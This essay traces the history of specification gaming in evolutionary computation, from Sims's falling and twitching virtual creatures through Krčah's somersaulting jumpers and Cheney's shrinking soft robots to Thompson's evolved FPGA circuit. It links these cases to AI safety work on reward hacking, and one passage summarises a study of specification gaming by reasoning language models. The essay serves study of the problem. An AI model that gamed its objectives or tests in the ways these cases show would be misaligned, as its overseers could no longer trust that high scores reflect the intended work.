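# Specification gaming in evolutionary computation and artificial life before AI safety

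## Evolutionary search, fitness functions and the meaning of specification gaming

Evolutionary computation is the branch of computer science that looks for solutions to problems by imitating natural selection. A program creates many candidate solutions at random, then repeatedly scores them, discards most of the poor ones and makes altered copies of the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s. According to Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing*, researchers in two places in the United States and one in Germany turned it into working methods during the 1960s. They developed these methods separately for about fifteen years, and the field came to see them as one technology only in the early 1990s.

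From about that time, people who evolved simulated animals, electronic circuits and computer programs kept finding that the best-scoring candidate was useless. It scored well because the search had found a gap in the scoring rule or a bug in the simulator. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, later called this specification gaming and took some of their best-known examples from evolutionary work. It is less clear how much the evolutionary researchers had already understood, since someone can recognize and fix one such failure without seeing it as part of a general problem.

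### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, and varies them to make the next generation. It stores each candidate as a genome, which may be a string of bits, a list of numbers or something more elaborate. The fitness function is the automatic score that decides which candidates reproduce. The general scheme that Eiben and Schoenauer give comes to five steps:

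1. **Initialisation.** The program fills the population with random candidates.
2. **Evaluation.** It computes the fitness of each one.
3. **Selection.** It picks parents, favouring high fitness. In tournament selection, a very common method, it draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them.
4. **Variation.** Crossover combines parts of two parents' genomes into a child. Mutation makes a random change, usually a small one, to a single genome.
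5. **Replacement.** It scores the children, drops some of the population to make room for them, and goes back to selection until time runs out or a candidate is good enough.

Mutation and crossover change candidates without regard to fitness, so only the scores direct the search. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. They also say that calculating fitness takes 99% of the total computation in most real-world problems. Designers therefore have a strong reason to prefer a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and to calculate it in a simulation instead of on a physical machine.

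*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident, and *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gave that robot an evolved controller. A small invented example based on this robot shows how a controller can score well without doing what its designer intended. The designer wants a clean floor and scores each controller by the number of messes it sweeps up. The office starts with six messes. A genome consists of two numbers: *t*, the number of waste bins the robot tips over on arrival, and *s*, the number of messes it then tries to sweep. Each tipped bin adds five messes.

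| Controller | *t* | *s* | Messes swept (the score) | Messes left (what the designer cares about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Controller B does the job perfectly but comes second. Suppose the algorithm keeps the top two, C and B, and breeds two children from them. Child E takes *t* = 1 from C and *s* = 6 from B, but a mutation turns the 6 into a 9, so E sweeps nine messes out of eleven. Child F takes *t* = 0 from B and *s* = 7 from C, and finds only six messes to sweep. The scores are now 9 for E, 7 for C, and 6 each for B and F. The algorithm again keeps the top two, E and C. After two rounds of selection, every surviving controller tips over a bin, and both perfect cleaners, B and F, have been eliminated.

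The arithmetic behind this is simple. In every case

messes left = 6 + 5*t* − score.

As long as *t* stays at zero, each extra point means one mess fewer, so the score measures exactly what the designer wants. But a controller that leaves the bins alone can never score more than 6, while one that tips *t* bins can reach 6 + 5*t*. Once sweeping has improved enough to reach 6, only controllers that tip bins can score higher. A later descendant with *t* = 4 and *s* = 20 would score 20, more than three times the maximum without tipping bins, and leave six messes on the floor, as many as it found. A mutation could return *t* to zero at any point, but the resulting controller would score at most 6 and lose to those that tip bins.

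Every step of the algorithm has worked correctly here. The designer could change the score, for instance to the number of messes the robot's camera still sees at the end. A robot that disables its camera then gets a perfect score, one of the possibilities Amodei and colleagues raise for their own robot. Lehman describes this as normal in evolutionary computation: the experimenter patches the fitness function, and the patch may allow a different exploit, which needs another patch.

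### Selection with and without a target

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, compares a designer who selects with an explicit fitness function to a racehorse breeder, who decides which animals should have offspring. This kind of selection is usual in engineering, where the designer wants a particular result, such as a walking gait. Fitness could then be the distance a simulated robot covers before it falls.

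In open-ended selection, nobody sets a target or writes a fitness function. The candidates are programs that copy their own code, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time or memory. Those that copy themselves faster or survive longer become more common. This is closer to natural evolution, and researchers mostly use it to study how evolution works, not to build things. It is a central method of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial media. The wider term digital evolution covers both modes of selection, as long as both the algorithm and the genetic material exist in a computer. It excludes "wet" artificial life, which looks for new chemical or physical substrates.

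A self-copying program has no stated objective to game, but its experimenter still has intentions and usually writes some of them into the artificial world as rules, penalties or tests. A variant that gets around one of these and keeps copying itself will spread. The mismatch here is between the rule and its purpose, whereas in the robot example it was between the score and the clean floor. The two cases seem similar enough to treat together.

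Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm that evolves computer programs. It typically represents each program as a tree of nested expressions, and its crossover and mutation operators change those trees, for example by exchanging branches between two parents. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things the user must supply: the variables and constants the programs may use, the basic functions they may call, the fitness measure, some settings for the run, and a rule for when to stop. The first two determine what a program can do. Only the fitness measure contains information about what the program is for, and because programs can do so many things, there may be many ways to satisfy it.

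### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this definition, which covers both a student who copies a classmate's homework and a robot that tips over bins. The term came into general use through *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of cases that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna posted on her blog on 2 April 2018. From the start, the definition included evolutionary algorithms that game the fitness function. The list also reserved the term for clear hacks, so a robot that merely cleans badly does not count.

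Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal in machine learning, the number that training pushes a system to increase. Amodei and colleagues brought the term into use in June 2016 as the name of one of five research problems, and recent work such as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) still traces it to them. They presented it as a generalisation of "wireheading", the neuroscience term for direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* had already surveyed the literature on wireheading in machines in 2013.

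A researcher who watched a simulated population exploit a bug in 1994 therefore had neither label, but that proves little about whether the idea was available. Economists already had Goodhart's law, which Lehman quotes in its best-known wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The robot's score fits this description. It is an excellent measure of cleaning among controllers that happen to leave the bins alone, but a bad one after evolution has selected for high scores.

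Specification gaming is easily confused with negative side effects and with solutions that are surprising but good. A robot that cleans the whole office but breaks a vase on the way has achieved its goal and caused unacceptable damage, which Lehman, following Amodei and colleagues, calls a negative side effect. To distinguish gaming from good solutions, Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over, when its designers wanted the block stacked on another, with Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. They place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The distinction depends on the designer's intention. They add that finding a loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how powerful a search method is.

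The term "reward hacking" is now used in two senses. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates the exploitation of a misspecified reward, where training on a flawed score reinforces behaviour nobody wanted, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it in words. The evolutionary cases are of the first kind. The bin-tipping controller has no representation of its score, and neither do the creatures, circuits and programs of the 1990s. Their makers freely used words like "cheat" and "trick", which are shorthand for the effects of repeated selection on a population.

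### Wrong measures and faulty simulators

An exploit is a loophole in a measure, test or simulator that a candidate uses to score well. Many exploits come from a wrong measure, where the computer calculates the score correctly but the score tracks something other than what the designer wants. Others come from a faulty simulator, where the measure might work in the physical world but an error in the simulated world gives candidates unearned points. Lehman and colleagues classify anecdotes of these two types as "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", though the latter also includes hardware faults.

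A rough way to identify the source is to imagine building the winning candidate. A physical robot that tips over four bins would still sweep up its twenty messes. But a real wall would stop a robot that reached extra messes in simulation by passing through a wall because the program failed to register the collision. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the physical world the reality gap, and it makes behaviour evolved in one fail in the other. Simulator bugs are an extreme form of it.

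A misspecified fitness function can be hard to distinguish from a faulty simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe William Punch's work with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the cage-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists had a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the energy it calculated served as the fitness function. The algorithm achieved a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had missed that case. After a patch, the next run broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but the code that computed the fitness score was also the faulty physics model.

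Krakovna and colleagues go further and attribute all of these cases to the specification rather than to the bug itself. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, and regard a simulator bug as a failure of abstraction. The designer assumed something false about the world in which the task takes place, probably without thinking of it. Someone who designs a traffic-routing system and assumes that the roads' control software has no security holes makes the same kind of mistake, with no simulator involved. This is a persuasive reason to treat both sources as one problem. The distinction still matters for the history, because a researcher who can blame the simulator has something obvious to fix and less reason to question fitness functions in general.

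### Noticing, generalising and posing a research problem

Recognising a failure of this sort can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

*Noticing* means observing a particular failure and seeing how it came about. Lehman and colleagues recount how Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn which foods were poisonous. The three researchers found that the best networks ignored the food entirely, and traced this to a schedule in which food and poison always alternated.

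*Generalising* means stating that one should expect failures of this kind across a class of systems. Goodhart's law is such a generalisation, covering any measure that people turn into a target.

*Posing a research problem* means studying the general failure itself, with definitions, measurements and proposed solutions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for language models. It defines a gamed action as one that is unintended and scores highly, measures how often models take such actions in eight purpose-built settings, and tests whether explicit instructions or a permitted way out of the task reduce the rate.

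Someone who notices specification gaming does not necessarily need to go on to the other two. Once Ellefsen and his colleagues randomised the order of the food, their experiment on learning could proceed. If each bad objective is a separate mistake by a separate designer, whoever corrects it has missed nothing. Amodei and colleagues argue against this view because they think wrong objectives have general causes. If they are right, a patch leaves the cause in place. Even someone who generalises may go no further, since a person can believe that all measures get gamed, much as a programmer believes all software has bugs, and carry on with the work.

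A sentence in a methods section describing a loophole and its repair is evidence that researchers noticed specification gaming. A warning to colleagues that any fitness function will produce such results is evidence that they generalised from it. Evidence that they treated it as a research problem would be an experiment designed to study the failure itself, using the evolved creature or circuit only to produce it.

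## Karl Sims's virtual creatures and their successors

In 1994 Karl Sims, working at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, published two papers and a four-minute film about virtual animals made of blocks, whose bodies and movements had evolved in simulation. The creatures swam, crawled, hopped and fought over a cube. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, still rank them among the most iconic products of digital evolution. In his first attempts to evolve walking, however, tall, stiff bodies that fell over scored highest.

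### One graph for body and controller

Sims came to evolution from computer graphics. Setting every position by hand gives an animator full control but may produce implausible motion, while simulating forces produces plausible motion but makes it hard to get a character to do anything in particular. Sims proposed letting evolution find both the body and the forces. He acknowledged that users would give up some control, but expected them to keep much of the rest by choosing the fitness criteria.

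A creature's genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node specifies a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, how far the joint can turn, and how many times the program may repeat the block. Each connection gives the position, angle and scale of the next block, and can mirror it. The program starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding blocks as it goes. Suppose a body node has two connections to a leg node, one of them mirrored, and the leg node connects to itself with a limit of three. These two nodes produce seven blocks, which form a body and two symmetrical legs of three segments each.

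The same graph holds the controller. Each node contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors, so every copied leg has its own copy of the circuitry. Sensors detect joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. Each neuron computes one of 23 functions, including sums, thresholds and oscillators. Effectors turn the signals into forces at the joints, up to a maximum that depends on how thick the blocks are. Sims remarked that such controllers can be hard to understand, and he considered it a benefit of evolution that people don't need to understand them.

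A typical population had 300 creatures. The fittest 60 survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with fitter parents producing more. Of the offspring, 40% came from mutating a single parent, 30% from crossover, and 30% from grafting, which attaches a piece of one parent's graph to the other's. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a Connection Machine with 32 processors.

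Evolving 300 creatures for 100 generations takes 30,000 tests. At about ten simulated seconds per test, that is more than 80 hours of movement, minus the time the program saved by stopping hopeless cases early. Sims thought that watching and scoring every trial would take too much patience. He inspected the most successful creatures after each run, so a loophole could dominate a population for many generations before anybody saw it.

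He used the following scores for the three basic tasks.

| Task | Simulated world | Score | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | No gravity, water resistance | Distance the centre of mass travels per unit of time | Uses the greatest distance from the start, so that circling earns little; gives extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push earns less |
| Walking | Gravity, and a ground surface with friction | Speed, ignoring vertical motion | Lets the body settle before scoring starts |
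| Jumping | A ground surface | Greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part | Alternatively, the average height of that part |

In a fourth task, creatures followed a light, and their score was their average speed towards it over several trials with the light in different places.

Sims may have made the adjustments for swimming because he saw creatures circle or coast, or only because he foresaw that they would. There is no such doubt about walking, because Lehman and colleagues describe what evolved before he added the settling period.

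### Falling instead of walking

Some simple mechanics show why a tower did so well. Take a rigid, uniform pole of height *h*, standing upright. It topples, its foot stays in place, and it ends up flat on the ground. Its centre of mass, which began directly above the foot, has moved forward by *h*/2. Over a ten-second test,

average speed = (*h*/2) ÷ 10 seconds = *h*/20 per second.

A 2-metre pole that falls over scores 0.1 metres per second, and a 10-metre pole scores 0.5. Neither needs joints, muscles or neurons. Under ordinary gravity, a 10-metre pole that starts one degree off vertical takes a little over four seconds to land, so it lands before the test ends and receives its full score.

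The formula also explains why the towers would keep growing. The score is proportional to height, so a pole that is 10% taller scores 10% more. Sims's mutations changed numbers by amounts relative to their current size, so a tall body could grow by 10% as readily as a short one. A tower could improve by increasing a single number, while a crawling creature had to coordinate several joints before it could get anywhere.

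Some creatures also somersaulted. If the pole turned over once more after landing, pivoting on its head, its centre would finish 3*h*/2 from the start and its score would triple. A plain pole loses energy when it hits the ground, so it would need a push from a muscle to do this. The centre of a falling pole reaches a horizontal speed of √(*gh*)/3, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 10-metre pole this is 3.3 metres per second, more than six times its average speed over the test. A body that rolls on as it lands can keep some of that speed.

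Speed was a poor measure of walking as long as creatures could start the test with energy stored in their height. The simulator was not at fault, since a real tower would fall just as well. To fix the problem, Sims ran the simulation before scoring began, with friction and muscles switched off, until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Switching off friction presumably kept bodies from propping themselves up on splayed legs. A tower therefore fell before scoring and gained nothing from the fall, while a long creature that crawled was not penalised for its length.

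The same trick threatened the experiments in his other 1994 paper, where two creatures compete for a cube that lies between them. After eight simulated seconds, a creature at distance *d*₁ from the cube whose opponent is at distance *d*₂ scores

1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂),

which ranges from 0 to 2. A tower that simply drops onto the cube would do very well against a slow crawler. Sims called this strategy "inelegant" and took two precautions. He again let each body settle under gravity first. He also gave the creatures a starting line that depended on their height. An invisible plane rose from the ground in front of each creature and slanted away from the cube, back over the creature, which had to start in contact with both the plane and the ground. Taller bodies fitted under it only further back. If the plane rose at 45 degrees, for example, a tower of height *h* would have to stand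 at least *h* behind the line where the plane met the ground, and its tip could at best land on that line.

These measures discouraged falling but did not eliminate it. Sims describes some creatures that got to the cube by reaching out as they fell forward and landing on top of it. He lists them alongside the crawlers and rollers without complaint, so he apparently considered a fall combined with a reach elegant enough.

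### Free energy from the simulator

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first calculated motion with the Euler method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each small time step. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, so that the errors added up and the creatures moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

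A textbook example shows why fast movements are the dangerous ones. A weight on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy for ever. If it swings *f* times per second and the time step is Δ*t*, the Euler method multiplies its energy at each step by

1 + (2π*f*Δ*t*)².

With a time step of one thousandth of a second, a simulated weight on a spring that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy every second. One that swings ten times per second multiplies its energy by about 51 every second. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than springs, and the simulated water slowed them down. Still, this kind of error stays small in ordinary paddling and becomes very large in rapid twitching, so a programmer who checked the simulator on ordinary paddling would have found nothing wrong.

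In his own 1994 account, Sims describes a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which samples the forces several times per step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. He does not mention an Euler method. The two accounts are compatible if he replaced the integrator before he published. The word "first" in the later retelling suggests that he did, as does its statement that he patched the exploits. An adaptive step would also be a sensible fix for twitching. But Sims never says he chose it for this reason, and the retelling appeared 24 years after the event, so someone may have misremembered. If he did replace the integrator, readers of the 1994 papers saw the repaired simulator and none of the swimmers that had made the repair necessary.

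The jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to impossibly strong grasshoppers and say only that Sims patched the fault. A real animal can't launch itself by knocking two of its own parts together, because the forces on them are equal and opposite and cancel out.

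A similar story was in print by 1999. In an essay on the creatures, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles wrote that some had grown paddles and moved by hitting their own bodies with them, because of a bug in how the simulated world conserved momentum. She may be describing a version of the same bug or a closely related one.

### An "amusing" way to debug

Sims warned in both papers that the physics has to be reasonably accurate, because any bug that leaks energy, or even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures." He called this "a lazy and often amusing approach for debugging a physical modeling system," though not necessarily the most practical one.

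Sims's word "inevitably" applies to bugs he had not yet found and to simulators that other people had not yet written, so he had clearly generalised from his own cases. He repeated the passage, which suggests he thought readers needed to know this.

Sims's general warning was narrower than specification gaming, however, because it covered only errors in the physics. He separately discussed the towers, which needed no error, remarking that it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling over. He did not connect the two, and he never wrote that a correct simulator with a sensible-looking score would inevitably produce trouble as well. He came closest when writing about future work, where he noted how difficult it becomes to define explicit tests that select for "interesting" behaviour. His concern there was getting creatures to become more complex, and he hoped that competition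 between them would help.

The second sentence turns the whole matter into a question of the programmer's time. Evolution finds the bugs, the programmer fixes them, and the only complaint is that there are quicker ways to do it. For Sims's purposes this was reasonable. A twitching swimmer could do no worse than spoil an animation, and the warning sits in a section on physical simulation that he kept short because simulation was not the emphasis of the paper. (Other researchers later took the debugging idea seriously and used evolution to look for faults on purpose.)

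Sims also presented the failures as entertainment. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the page that accompanies his film, Sims (1994) directs visitors to a video of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". He kept nearly all of these creatures out of his papers.

### Taylor and Massey's commercial physics engine

For several years few people built anything comparable. Chaumont, Egli and Adami attribute this partly to the software's complexity and its dependence on specialised machines in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*. By the end of the decade ordinary PCs were fast enough, and companies were selling physics engines, ready-made simulators that programmers could add to games. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 while working at one of these companies, MathEngine, and describe how they did it in *Recent Developments in the Evolution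 of Morphologies and Controllers*.

Some researchers who had read Sims closely still found it surprisingly difficult to reward creatures just for moving forwards. Their simplest score was the distance the centre of mass travelled during the test. In early generations, it favoured swimmers that gave one push and then coasted to a halt.

This failure had a different cause from the falling towers. The score correctly ranked continuous swimming above coasting after a single push, since a creature that kept pushing would have gone further. But a creature that pushed once already did far better than the random creatures of the first generations, so its descendants took over the population, and often no easy mutation led from one push to many. A score can therefore rank the right behavior highest and still lead evolution away from it. Taylor and Massey tried Sims's remedy of giving more weight to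 speed late in the test, which helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

Other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. The pair tried different ways of measuring position, such as by the body part that had moved least. They also varied the test length between 10 and 50 simulated seconds, and found that no length could guarantee that a creature would behave the same way after the test.

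They concluded from all this, as Sims had not, that whatever the fitness function, "there often seems to be a way for creatures to score highly" without doing what its designers had hoped. They thought a sufficiently careful specification could presumably rule out every undesired behaviour, but writing very detailed fitness functions would defeat their purpose, which was to type in a general description of a task and get a creature back.

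This statement concerns scores in general and the drawbacks of patching them. It appeared fifteen years before Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking as a research problem, but it takes up only a few sentences of an article about something else. Taylor and Massey added that simple functions sometimes work anyway, considered their goal at least partly met, and went on to describe their corkscrew swimmers.

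Seven years after Sims, Taylor and Massey still had trouble with simulated physics, even though they used a commercial engine from a company that specialised in it. They generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures produced forces too great for the engine to resolve at that step. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. The engine gave warnings when this was about to happen, so the program counted them and stopped the test of any creature that had triggered too many. It also checked for impossible speeds. Taylor and Massey had tried other engines by then and found weaknesses in all of them. They expected every project of this type to need similar checks, since an evolutionary algorithm will "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses.

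### Two attempts to define a jump

Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague built another descendant of Sims's system and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, he began by scoring each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

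A tower could easily match a jumper's score. If a jumper's centre of gravity sits halfway up its body, it peaks at about 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 centimetres. A motionless uniform pole also has its centre of gravity at half its height, so a pole 29 centimetres tall gets the same score, and any taller pole scores higher.

To exclude towers, Krčah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower then scored nothing, because its foot, the lowest block, stayed down. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first. Because most of its weight was in the head, the body turned about a point near the top, so the foot swung up in a wide arc and reached its greatest height while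 the rest of the creature was falling.

Both scores rewarded tall bodies, the original for standing and the repaired one for somersaulting. The repaired score failed because it tracked a single block chosen at the start. Sims had used the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, as seems natural, a standing tower and a somersaulting pole both score close to zero. A better definition had therefore been in print for more than a decade, in work that Krčah was explicitly building on. It would not have ruled out Sims's own grasshoppers, which really did leave the ground.

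In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) used jumping as one of four tasks to compare a new evolutionary algorithm with a standard one. For each task he set a winning score and counted how many fitness evaluations each algorithm needed to reach it, up to a limit of 30,000. His slides mention neither towers nor poles, but he may well have settled on a sound jumping score by then, so the omission is no reason to doubt the comparison. Such a comparison does depend heavily on somebody having looked at the winners, because a somersaulting pole that reached the winning score would count as a quick success.

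### Soft robots that shrank

In 2013 Nick Cheney and three colleagues published a system that evolved soft robots out of small cells, some acting as muscle and others as supporting tissue. To save computing time, their simulator used the rule of thumb that bodies with fewer cells were more stable, and simulated them in longer, coarser time steps than larger bodies.

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated robots that evolved to be only a few cells in size, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the program registered a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells back out with an upward force. This added energy that the robots had not generated themselves, and they vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor.

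A simple model shows why a longer step was worth so much. A cell that moves down at speed *v* can sink as far as *v*Δ*t* before the program notices. If the ground then acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, the energy it hands back is

½*k*(*v*Δ*t*)²,

so doubling the time step quadruples the free energy. Sims had guarded against this in 1994: when a collision went too deep, his simulator went back and took a shorter step.

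Sims's twitching creatures exploited an error that was the same for every creature. In Cheney's system, a creature's genome affected how accurately the program tested it. Selection could therefore favour bodies that made their own tests less reliable, and losing cells was an easy way to do this.

Cheney and his colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The changes to the damping and time step improved the physics. The larger minimum size left the physics unchanged but excluded the bodies that had exploited it, along with any small robot that might have walked properly.

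### Hayles on what the repairs reveal

Hayles argued in a 1999 essay that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness criteria and become explicit when he intervenes, encouraging what he finds interesting and forbidding what he finds inelegant. She used Sims's handling of the falling towers as an example. In her view, the simulation's meaning comes from the interaction among the designer, the simulated world, the creatures and the people watching them.

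Sims wanted creatures to move by their own effort, but a score for speed does not measure that, and only the settling period shows that he intended it. *Emergent Morphology*, which describes a similar system from the same period, lists extra terms that reward a creature for holding its head high and penalise it for moving its head about, to encourage more realistic behaviour. These terms were evidently an attempt to express in numbers how an animal should carry itself.

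Her reading also implies that even a careful specification cannot exclude every undesired behaviour in advance, because designers find out what they meant only by seeing behaviour they did not intend. Krčah's two scores seem to support her. Sims's definition of a jump suggests that she is only partly right, because better wording would have excluded both the tower and the pole before anyone had seen either.

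Simulator bugs fit her account less easily. Sims knew that he wanted momentum conserved before he saw a creature with paddles. Even so, a designer can change what they want. The biologist Thomas Ray adapted Sims's system and removed the fitness function. His *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets Video* presents 22 creatures that he bred by hand for their form, colour and movement. Taylor and Massey report that he deliberately picked some whose parts flew apart and came back together, the same instability that their own program was built to reject. He rejected only those that never recovered.

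What counts as cheating also depends on the task. In the mid-2000s, Chaumont and two colleagues rebuilt Sims's system and selected for throwing a block as far as possible. One creature started upside down, standing on the block. It jerked itself into a somersault, released the block at the highest point and crashed to the ground. Tipping over and somersaulting would be a fault to correct in a walking test, but the researchers called this creature "the acrobat" and compared it to a footballer taking a long throw-in.

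## Evolved circuits that used the physics of the chip and the room

From the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson and his colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits on physical devices and scored each one by measuring its output. They called this intrinsic evolution. It used no simulator, so there were no simulator errors to exploit, but some of the best circuits depended on stray effects inside a chip, on the temperature of the laboratory or on radio waves from nearby computers. Writers on AI risk later retold these results alongside Sims's falling towers. However, the Sussex researchers had hoped that evolution would use physics in unfamiliar ways, so it is harder to say that anything went wrong in their experiments.

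### A circuit evolved on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuitry a user can change with software. It has a grid of small cells, and the bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) described the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip. Thompson's chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, and could also pass signals from one neighbour to another. No setting could damage the chip, so Thompson could safely load random ones.

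He used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so the genome was 1,800 bits long. The initial population was 50 random strings. In each generation the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, using crossover 70% of the time and mutating 2.7 bits per child on average.

The circuit had to tell apart two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, each supplied as a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the wave, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes a signal on in less than five nanoseconds, so a signal that went through all hundred cells in a row would take less than half a microsecond, whereas the 10 kHz tone stays at each level for 50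 microseconds. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that human designers work with simplified models of their components and must restrict the circuit so that the models stay accurate. A digital designer, for example, treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors take a moment to settle, so the designer usually adds a clock that makes the rest of the circuit wait for them. An evolutionary algorithm that measures real hardware needs no such model, so the three concluded that it could also do without the restrictions. Thompson therefore wanted evolution to be able to use the physical behaviour of the silicon, including behaviour that digital designers suppress.

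### The score and the run

To test a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If *R*₁ is the total of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone and *R*₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz tone, then

fitness = (1/10) × |*k*₁*R*₁ − *k*₂*R*₁₀|.

A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other. Because the score uses an absolute value, either tone can be the one that produces the high output.

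Thompson set *k*₁ to 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ to 1/30,527.973 so that a circuit connecting the input straight to the output would score zero. Such a circuit is useless because its output is high half the time for both tones. The integrator's readings for the two copied waves still differed by about 0.7%, judging from the constants. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this difference gave copying circuits enough fitness to trap the population.

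An earlier scoring method had also failed. It recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 1 from a 0, so it missed the small improvements that evolution needs. Thompson concluded that developing a good evaluation method can be a "non-trivial task". Taylor and Massey later had the same kind of trouble with their coasting swimmers.

The best circuit then changed as follows.

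| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, and high for 10 kHz apart from rapid glitches |
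| 3,500 | Apparently perfect, with rare unwanted spikes |
| About 4,100 | No more spikes |
| 5,000 | No visible change; end of the run |

Later accounts of the same run disagree about how long this took. Lehman and colleagues give 5,000 generations, while *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, a magazine article, gives 3,500. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each would take about two weeks over 5,000 generations, and Thompson put the whole experiment at two to three weeks.

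### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first traced every route a signal could take through the final circuit to reach the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any of these routes.

Thompson then looked for cells that did nothing. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp; otherwise it left the clamp on and tried another cell. These tests were longer than those during evolution, but some cells had such small effects that the program detected them only after clamping several. In those cases Thompson watched the oscilloscope himself for minutes at a time, waiting for stray spikes.

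Only 32 cells mattered, including some with no route to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top left corner, produced a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay. Clamping the computed output of another badly disrupted the circuit, even though that output went nowhere and the only active signals the cell carried were two passing through on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

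Further analysis at Sussex found that the circuit identified the tone within 200 nanoseconds of the input voltage falling, so it must have registered how long the voltage had been high. While the voltage was high, however, the researchers could detect no activity in any of the circuit's feedback loops. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The researchers suspected that a small unintended capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it. The unconnected cells mattered because they lay on or beside the paths of timing-sensitive signals.

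### Moving and heating the circuit

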